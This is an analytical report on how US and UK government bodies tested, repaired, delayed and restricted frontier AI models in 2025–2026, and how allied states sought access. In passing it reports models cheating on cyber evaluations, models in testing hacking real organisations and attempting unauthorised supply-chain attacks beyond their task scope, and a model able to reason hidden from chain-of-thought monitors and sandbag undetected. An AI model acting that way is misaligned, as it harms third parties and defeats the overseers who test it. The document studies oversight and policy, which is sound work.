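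The testers then measure what the model can do. UK AISI has 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into over many steps. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes an example from April 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's previous model. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network in 2 of 10 attempts. A lab can compare scores like these with its own when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold such as High or Critical.

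Testing the safeguards takes longer because it happens in rounds. Testers look for a "jailbreak", a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. They report what they find, the lab changes the safeguard, and the testers try again. OpenAI and UK AISI worked like this from May to August 2025 and met about once a week. OpenAI built special configurations for the testers and switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts. Anthropic kept daily contact with its testers at the busiest times.

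For some questions about weapons, officials need to compare a model's answers with secret information, so the American agreements allow testing in classified settings. The lab may then learn that an answer is dangerous without learning everything the officials know about why. It may later summarise the results in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe the tests and safeguards.

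A poor test can make a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute found that standard evaluations limit an AI agent's computing power, and that raising the limit changes the measured capability. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers therefore need time to rerun tests with larger computing budgets and read through what the model did, but they are often short of time before a launch.

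Tests can also do harm. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran models in a cyber range with their cyber safeguards switched off and with live internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some of them went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. Missing safeguards and realistic tools make a test more informative, but they also made this one dangerous. UK AISI documented 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI attributed two unsanctioned actions to Sol. The instructions had named some systems as off limits but had not explained how the models could use the open internet, and UK AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. On 1 October, it reported that it had made changes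 to its security and still had work to do.

### Safeguards repaired

The clearest example of testing that led to a fix is ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. CAISI got early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked, and then attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the staff found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they later found an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

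This is good evidence that outside testers mattered, because OpenAI's own tests had missed the flaws, as the company publicly acknowledged. But CAISI found them only after the product was on sale, so the case isn't an example of a pre-release test preventing a fault from reaching customers.

UK AISI's work on biological misuse began earlier and lasted longer. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed the products, corrected how it enforced its rules and retrained some of its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous material. By OpenAI's account, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. Finding a general way past them then required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before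 the attack succeeded.

OpenAI may not have needed UK AISI to find these faults. It was also running more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, which might have exposed some of them. OpenAI also pointed out that UK AISI had inside information and privileges that a criminal would lack, so some of the failures would have been much harder to find from outside. The company had not tied the work to any particular launch, and it released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while the testing continued.

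Anthropic credits government testers with the largest engineering change. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment. They found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifiers. One jailbreak worked so generally that Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. Anthropic does not say which agency found the jailbreak, whether it was found before a release, or whether the redesign caused any delay.

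Bargaining theory helps explain why these repairs happened without any threat. Fixing a fault takes a lab little effort, and a lab that has just learned of a security hole wants to close it anyway. The findings also came from areas where officials were likely to know things that the lab did not, which is when the theory predicts that a right to be heard matters. Anthropic names cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) as the expertise governments bring. We can infer little from these repairs about what would happen if a finding called for a three-month delay.

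### A release narrowed: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyber attacks, on 3 September 2026. The company strengthened its protections against cyber misuse and revised Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted users. Two days before the release, Axios had reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI also began monitoring every external use in which Astra operates tools, which takes considerable computing power. The monitoring system is based on the one OpenAI had built for its own staff.

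These restrictions followed from OpenAI's own rules and evidence. In explaining the Critical rating, OpenAI describes Astra breaking out of a web browser's protections and gaining full control of a hardened operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company relied on automated benchmarks, its own experts and tests by Irregular, a private security firm. Once OpenAI had rated the model Critical, the company's framework required stronger safeguards regardless of any government's view.

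UK AISI's tests in the system card concern a different question: could people still supervise this model by reading its reasoning? Before it acts, a model like Astra writes out a chain of thought, a running text that a monitor can search for signs of trouble. UK AISI ran four tests and found reasons for concern:

- Astra could do much more without writing anything down. With no written reasoning, it solved competition maths problems rated at about 31 minutes of human effort half the time. For its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was under four minutes.
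- Told to keep its written reasoning within some constraint, Astra did so in 93 per cent of samples, against 48 per cent for Sol. The control weakened over longer stretches.
- Its reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear, though readers could generally follow it.
- On long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries that outside users receive were missing. UK AISI had intended to use those summaries for monitoring in its own cyber tests.

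UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but made no claim about whether the model would succeed. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and its testing time was limited. It also warned that Astra might have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the first result.

OpenAI's own tests gave similar results. When it told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11 per cent of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. UK AISI therefore confirmed a problem OpenAI already knew about, so it is hard to credit the institute with any particular safeguard.

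On 28 September UK AISI published a result that fitted less well with OpenAI's account. In simulations, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. In these attacks, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release version with its cyber classifiers switched off completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that the model sometimes exceeded the limits of its task even when the testers had made them explicit.

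OpenAI had written in the system card that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI's findings and the independent testers' may both be right, because a model can behave better in ordinary programming and worse in a simulated cyber attack with its classifiers off. A customer who read only OpenAI's figures would have missed the second possibility, which is a strong reason to have independent testers.

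There is no sign that the result changed the release. UK AISI published it 25 days after the launch, and the system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no response to it. The log mainly records edits to the card, so OpenAI may have changed a safeguard without noting it there.

### Work paused and a release dropped

The pauses around Astra also began inside OpenAI. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security controls it had adopted after the Hugging Face incident. The pause was already under way when OpenAI announced it, in the same statement that promised to work with government agencies to test the model. OpenAI has not said how much the pause delayed Astra's release.

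The most drastic decision concerned Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI dropped its planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up the launch must have been a much bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than spending a day fixing ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI may still release the model later in some form.

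UK AISI had found the same kind of fault in GPT-6 Astra, and published its finding on the day the shelving became news. The government finding could have prompted OpenAI to look harder for out-of-scope behaviour in the next model, but OpenAI could just as well have known about the fault for weeks before hearing of it from the institute. Dated correspondence between the two would be needed to tell which happened, and neither has published any.

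In the accounts described here, OpenAI, Anthropic, NIST and UK AISI report no case of a government test delaying or cancelling a release. The US government did affect release dates in 2026, but through orders and requests, some of them under the June 2026 executive order, and not through any right in CAISI's testing agreements.

### What the published record leaves out

Companies wrote most of the detailed public history of repairs. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The testing bodies followed with short posts, UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which referred readers to the companies' websites for details. Each lab could choose which faults to describe and had good reason to pick those it had fixed.

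Outsiders cannot work out how often a finding leads to a repair. Only a few findings from CAISI's evaluations are public in any detail. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but that total does not show how serious they were or how many the labs did not fix. If a tester recommended a delay and the lab refused, both might keep quiet, the tester to keep its access and the lab to protect its reputation.

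Testing may also have more effect than the record shows, because a lab that knows government experts will examine a model may fix obvious faults before handing it over.

### Arguments over voluntary access

Supporters of access agreements argue first that government testers have expertise that private ones lack. A lab can hire security researchers, and OpenAI used private testers for Astra, including Irregular and SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks. But private testers lack a state's secret intelligence. Government testers can also work with more than one lab, and what they learn at one company makes them better at examining the next. The 2025 repairs support this argument, but mostly for cyber security and biology. They are no evidence that officials would help much with ordinary product faults.

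Another reason for access is trust, since customers and foreign governments may believe a public institute when they would discount the developer's own assurances. An institute earns that trust only if it can publish bad news. UK AISI published bad news about Astra and also disclosed its own failure to contain models during testing. It had been testing models since November 2023 but did not publish its first analysis of broader trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until December 2025.

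Critics reply that these access arrangements depend on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the 17 days in autumn 2026 when Washington interrupted UK AISI's access, which showed how easily a third party could disturb the arrangement. Some British politicians want to put access into law. But a legal right to see "the model" might entitle an inspector only to a copy and a manual. Through voluntary cooperation, UK AISI got custom configurations, unfinished safeguards and the private reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, and it has also stress-tested the systems labs use to monitor models internally. A legal right would still be a valuable fallback, so long as testers rarely had to use it.

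Short test windows are a more practical complaint, and the unfinished tests on Astra support it. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend continuous work over one-off tests before a launch, because testers find subtler faults once they know a system well. That is a convincing argument when the aim is to repair faults. But continuous testing doesn't produce a verdict by a particular date, and OpenAI could launch two products while it was under way. A government that wants its findings to affect whether a model is released needs a fixed date for the lab to hand over the model and a promise that the lab will wait for the results, and none of the published terms contains either.

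The last worry is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to examine. Testers need the labs' cooperation every few months and recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the labs. The British department that signed the memoranda was also seeking investment from the same companies, and the US government has made CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" on testing. UK AISI's later move to the centre of government separated testing somewhat from the department's commercial aims.

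Keeping industry people out also means losing their expertise. Collin Burns, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become CAISI's director in 2026. He was removed after four days because White House officials were uneasy about his links to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time, which may have had more to do with his removal than any concern for the centre's independence. Either way, CAISI lost a director with inside knowledge of two of the labs it tests.

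## How Washington delayed and cleared model releases in 2026

CAISI's testing agreements give the US government no right to hold up a release, but in June 2026 the government intervened by other means. It used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch, and OpenAI limited the launch of another model at the government's request. Both interventions came within weeks of an executive order that promised labs a voluntary system. In September, six companies signed further unenforceable promises at the White House.

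### The executive order of 2 June

In May, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of President Donald Trump's executive order on AI after inviting leading AI executives to it, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, attributes the postponement to concern that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The version Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to the shelved draft.

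Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a procedure. Under this procedure, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Officials and the developer choose those partners together to help secure critical infrastructure.

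Developers can decline any of this. The 30-day period is a maximum and ends when the first trusted partners get the model, so the order sets no minimum wait before a public launch. The order also doesn't specify what a developer should do if officials find a problem. A lab that opts in gives the government a right to test the model and a say in who gets it early.

The government can withhold benefits from a lab that stays out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues expect that such a lab could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner itself. Whether those losses outweigh a month's delay will depend on how much government business the lab wants.

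The order also has a clause providing that nothing in the same section authorises a mandatory licensing requirement for new models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the chief AI adviser at the White House, secured this clause because he thinks licensing leads to "regulatory capture" by the biggest labs. Officials can still require a licence under another law, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

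### The unpublished framework

Officials finished designing the voluntary framework on schedule, by 1 August, and briefed companies a few days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing, and said the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. An official confirmed the framework's completion in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but would not describe its contents.

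The White House has kept its AI testing framework secret. CBS News reported in September that nobody had to publish a review's results or name the companies that took part. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under freedom-of-information law and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the most important ones, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

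Some secrecy may be justified, because details of a cyber benchmark could help an attacker. *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, accepts this but argues that officials could safely publish the evaluation criteria and the definition of a covered model. Otherwise, people may suspect that approval depends on a company’s political connections.

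Secrecy also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticizes the White House for largely leaving open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that missed the briefing has to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. This is also a problem for the government, because review before release matters most for open-weight models.

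OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review and released it on 3 September with restrictions that its own rules already required. Officials may have asked for more, or for nothing. As long as the terms and findings stay secret, the framework is poor evidence for any claim about government influence.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It released Fable to the general public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity tasks, and gave a limited group access to Mythos, which lacks some of those safeguards. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos.

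Another company, which Gold (2026) identifies as Amazon in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, soon told the government that it had done so. An administration official told Axios that the government tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

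At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Late that night, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer but kept its other models available.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. He did cite laws that restrict exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The official who spoke to Axios gave a more practical reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.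 Mythos can exploit software flaws unusually fast, so a delay would give defenders time to repair them. But this is a weak explanation for an order based on nationality, because an American criminal could misuse the model as easily as a foreign one.

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could detect them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without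 finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of cyber task.

Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases if officials applied the same standard to everyone. Government testing in 2025 supports the premise, since testers kept finding ways around both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published the demonstration that alarmed it, so outsiders cannot tell which side assessed the jailbreak correctly.

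### How an order about foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The licence requirement covered access "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The requirement therefore applied to a customer in Paris, a French visitor in Chicago and some of Anthropic's researchers.

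To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to establish each user's nationality or immigration status. Many people also reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists internal company tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passes requests to the model as possible routes to a violation. For example, if an American software company used Fable in its programming tools, a single engineer on a temporary visa could cause an unlicensed export. Anthropic cut off all users because it would otherwise have had to screen for such cases immediately or risk penalties.

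According to Anthropic, Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people. American customers lost access even though the order did not restrict them. Allies who had been relying on the models for cyber defence lost access too.

### The legal authority

The Commerce Department restricts sensitive exports through the Export Administration Regulations, whose legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Lawfare describes two features of this system that made the June order possible. The "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally needs.

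Officials had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. Greenberg Traurig believes the Anthropic order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Rep. Liccardo's office called the order a "significant new application" of those powers, with implications for the whole AI industry, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter sent to Lutnick six days after the order.

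The legal basis for Lutnick's restrictions was doubtful in places. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that he cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but restricted foreigners of every nationality and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A more basic problem, according to Tech Policy Press, is that the law is unsettled on whether using a model on a company's own servers counts as an export. The user receives the model's answers, but the model stays on those servers.

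Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department was therefore able to take a major product off the market within hours.

Anthropic complied with the order while publicly disagreeing with it. A legal challenge would probably have taken longer than the negotiations did, and defying the order in the meantime would have risked prosecution. The company had also recently filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and few investors would have welcomed a fight over criminal penalties. In terms of the bargaining model, Anthropic had no alternative to getting permission to sell its product and no reason to think the government was bluffing. The department withdrew the order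 within three weeks, so the doubts about the law remained unresolved.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and talks continued for the next two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to a list of organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 companies and institutions. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

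Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, thus came back first. This order made sense for controlling access, because officials could name everyone who would get Mythos but not everyone who would use a public product such as Fable. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
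|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A limited group |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, with stricter limits on cyber tasks | Customers chosen by Anthropic, with no export licence needed |

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about any malicious activity, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models" (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

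Anthropic was already doing much of this. It had a testing agreement with CAISI and monitored Fable for attempted misuse. The promise about future releases mattered more because it gave the government a right to be heard on models that did not yet exist. The threat to bring back the controls gives Anthropic a reason to keep that promise.

Anthropic brought Fable back with new classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. It warned that some ordinary coding and debugging requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, until it had refined the classifiers. It also promised to give the government access to models and safeguards before release and to provide staff for joint research. Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, noted that it was unclear which of the changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

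This is the clearest case in 2026 of a government changing a lab's deployment decision. Anthropic had launched the models, turned down a request to pause and publicly objected to the order before complying, so it evidently would not have withdrawn them on its own. It is much less clear whether the order made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, attackers could do the same things with other models throughout the shutdown, while defenders lost a useful tool.

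### GPT-5.6 and the power of a request

In late June, while Fable was still offline, the public learned that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Officials were worried about the model's advanced capabilities. OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch, although it had received no order like the one sent to Anthropic.

Labs had staged releases before. In April, Anthropic chose on its own to give an earlier version of Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

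Altman has an obvious commercial interest in choosing his own customers, but his objection is still serious. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems and improve its products before its rivals do, so officials who choose between banks are also giving some of them a business advantage. Officials could use that power to reward political friends, and if the criteria were secret, nobody could easily check. But the government may know from intelligence which utilities or hospitals are most exposed to attack, while a lab choosing alone might favour its largest customers. The June executive order has officials and developers choose partners together, in an attempt to use what both know.

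OpenAI probably would not have accepted these terms without the request, since it complained about them in public. It is less clear why OpenAI agreed when Anthropic had refused. The government had just shut down a competitor's best models, and OpenAI may have feared a similar order against GPT-5.6.

Other differences between the two cases could also explain the outcome. OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so a delay would not take the model away from existing users. The White House asked for a narrower release, a smaller concession than a complete pause. Anthropic had a worse relationship with the administration because of its dispute with the Pentagon, and it may have been less willing to trust an informal request. Two companies are too few to show how much the fear of an order contributed.

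Lutnick had to cite a legal basis in his letter to Anthropic, and lawyers could examine it and find the gaps. By contrast, a lab that agrees to a request has no order to challenge in court, and the government doesn't have to give reasons or set an end date. Requests may therefore be the easiest way for the government to delay a release, as well as the hardest for anyone else to scrutinise.

### Whether the government should have intervened

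In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that would be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order fell well short of that standard. Officials had published no threshold that Fable could have crossed, they gave Anthropic no detailed written evidence, and the restrictions applied "until further notice".

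Some people thought the government had been too slow to act. Levi and colleagues mention commentators who thought a voluntary approach was insufficient for the threats that certain models present. On the day the government lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anyone who takes that comparison seriously will find it strange that a company could decide for itself whether to release such a model. Fable had gone through voluntary testing before its release, but when officials later asked for a pause, Anthropic was free to refuse and did. On this view, the government was right to use whatever power it had, even if that power was designed for something else.

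The argument for some power to block a release is stronger than the argument for using it against Fable. Officials let the model return after 18 days with additional classifiers. The classifiers may have solved a serious problem, or the problem may never have been serious enough to justify a recall. The public evidence fits either explanation, and a process with written findings would have let people choose between them.

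Levi and colleagues also record the opposite fear, that the voluntary framework would lead to stricter regulation. Lutnick's announcement that the controls were ending gave that fear some support. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. A licensing system provides for approval before release, and the President had disclaimed any such system four weeks earlier.

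### The White House Accord

By September, several labs had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord created no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

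Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and make sure they did not break into other systems. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, would check that the monitoring worked. An independent board committee would read both sets of reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets no common standard for auditors or methods, so the companies can choose their own. They did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards.

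The Accord is less demanding than the June interventions were. Its auditors report to a company's board, and the published commitments give officials no power to delay a release. Monitoring and audits cost far less than postponing a launch, which helps explain why six competitors could sign on the same day. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are, and notes that they do not appear to extend to the wider AI industry.

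On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates, CNA reported, citing a White House statement. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce how they planned to monitor their models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to other systems. Minimum internal standards would have to be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

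These dates make the Accord easier to assess, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They do not show that the Accord has affected a release. News of OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra came out the day before the signing, so that decision does not show an effect either. A signatory could meet every deadline and still release a model that its auditor considered unsafe, if its board was satisfied.

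The government also has legal powers it could use alongside the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. A separate White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. If a company publicly promised an independent audit and never held one, the commission might treat the promise as deceptive. But it would have to prove that the company misled consumers, which is a difficult way to enforce a safety commitment and would probably come too late to stop a release.

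## How partner states sought access to American models in 2026

The June order against Anthropic cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in allied countries. Several allied governments had already spent two months asking for access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced it in April and supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair software flaws. The first group had about 50 members, most of them American. Banks, regulators and ministries outside the United States wanted to use the model before attackers had a similar one.

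For the rest of the year, partner states mostly asked for access, meaning permission for their companies to use a model or for their experts to test it. They often got access, but they rarely got a say in when a lab released a model, to whom and with what safeguards.

### India, Japan and the widening of Glasswing

India sought access in April. Glasswing had no Indian members, and officials feared for the country's power grids, telephone networks and banks. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, said the electronics ministry was talking to the US administration, to Anthropic and to companies already testing the model. According to Mint, the government wanted "equitable" access for Indian companies, without favouring some over others. One official also worried that the next lab with such a model might release it without warning. Mint does not report that India offered anything in return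 or threatened to withhold anything.

Japan seems to have sought access through the US government. Semafor noted in May that three Japanese banks had reportedly received Anthropic's Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. If the meeting led to the access, Japan succeeded by persuading the US government, without needing leverage over Anthropic. But the order of events is the only public evidence for this, and Anthropic may have chosen the banks for its own reasons.

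In June Anthropic widened access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung Electronics, the payments network SWIFT and NATO. Business Standard, citing the Financial Times, lists India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and several European countries among the additions, so India waited about two months.

The requests were probably not the only reason for the expansion, and they may only have given some countries access sooner. Anthropic said it chose organisations where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wanted industries that the first group had largely missed, such as water and health care. Large Indian and Japanese companies would have met those criteria whether or not their governments had asked. Anthropic also had a commercial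 reason to expand abroad, since it had filed for its stock-market listing the day before the announcement.

After June, Anthropic had less freedom to choose its partners. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that new members of Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme needed the US government's approval. The White House called participation voluntary. If the report is right, a foreign ministry that had persuaded Anthropic to admit it would still have needed that approval.

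### The EU's negotiation

The EU took longer to get access. In May, Semafor reported that Anthropic had refused EU regulators access to Mythos. OpenAI promptly offered the EU its own latest model, and the French developer Mistral was in talks with European banks about a model for cyber defence. The EU therefore had alternatives, though it is unclear whether either could match Mythos at the time.

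Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the organisations that joined Glasswing in June. The export-control order on Mythos 5 came the same month. The European Commission responded that security was a shared concern and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting.

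On 10 September, about four months after Anthropic's refusal became public, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

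The Commission had more to bargain with than India did, including a large market and legal powers over general-purpose models. It may have mentioned these advantages in private, but the public accounts describe a negotiation without threats. By the time ENISA began its tests, Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version, because Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for American organisations only.

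### Washington asks the labs to keep models from Britain

Britain started from a better position than the others, because UK AISI already tested leading models before their release. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model left out of this arrangement, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic didn't explain the decision, and said in its launch announcement only that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to reach more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

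Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation. They had worried for some time about losing access. In August, the Financial Times had reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government's work, had ordered an urgent assessment of that risk.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office for cyber policy. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Burnham had met Trump in New York on 22 September, during a trip on which he promoted UK AISI as a leader in AI safety.

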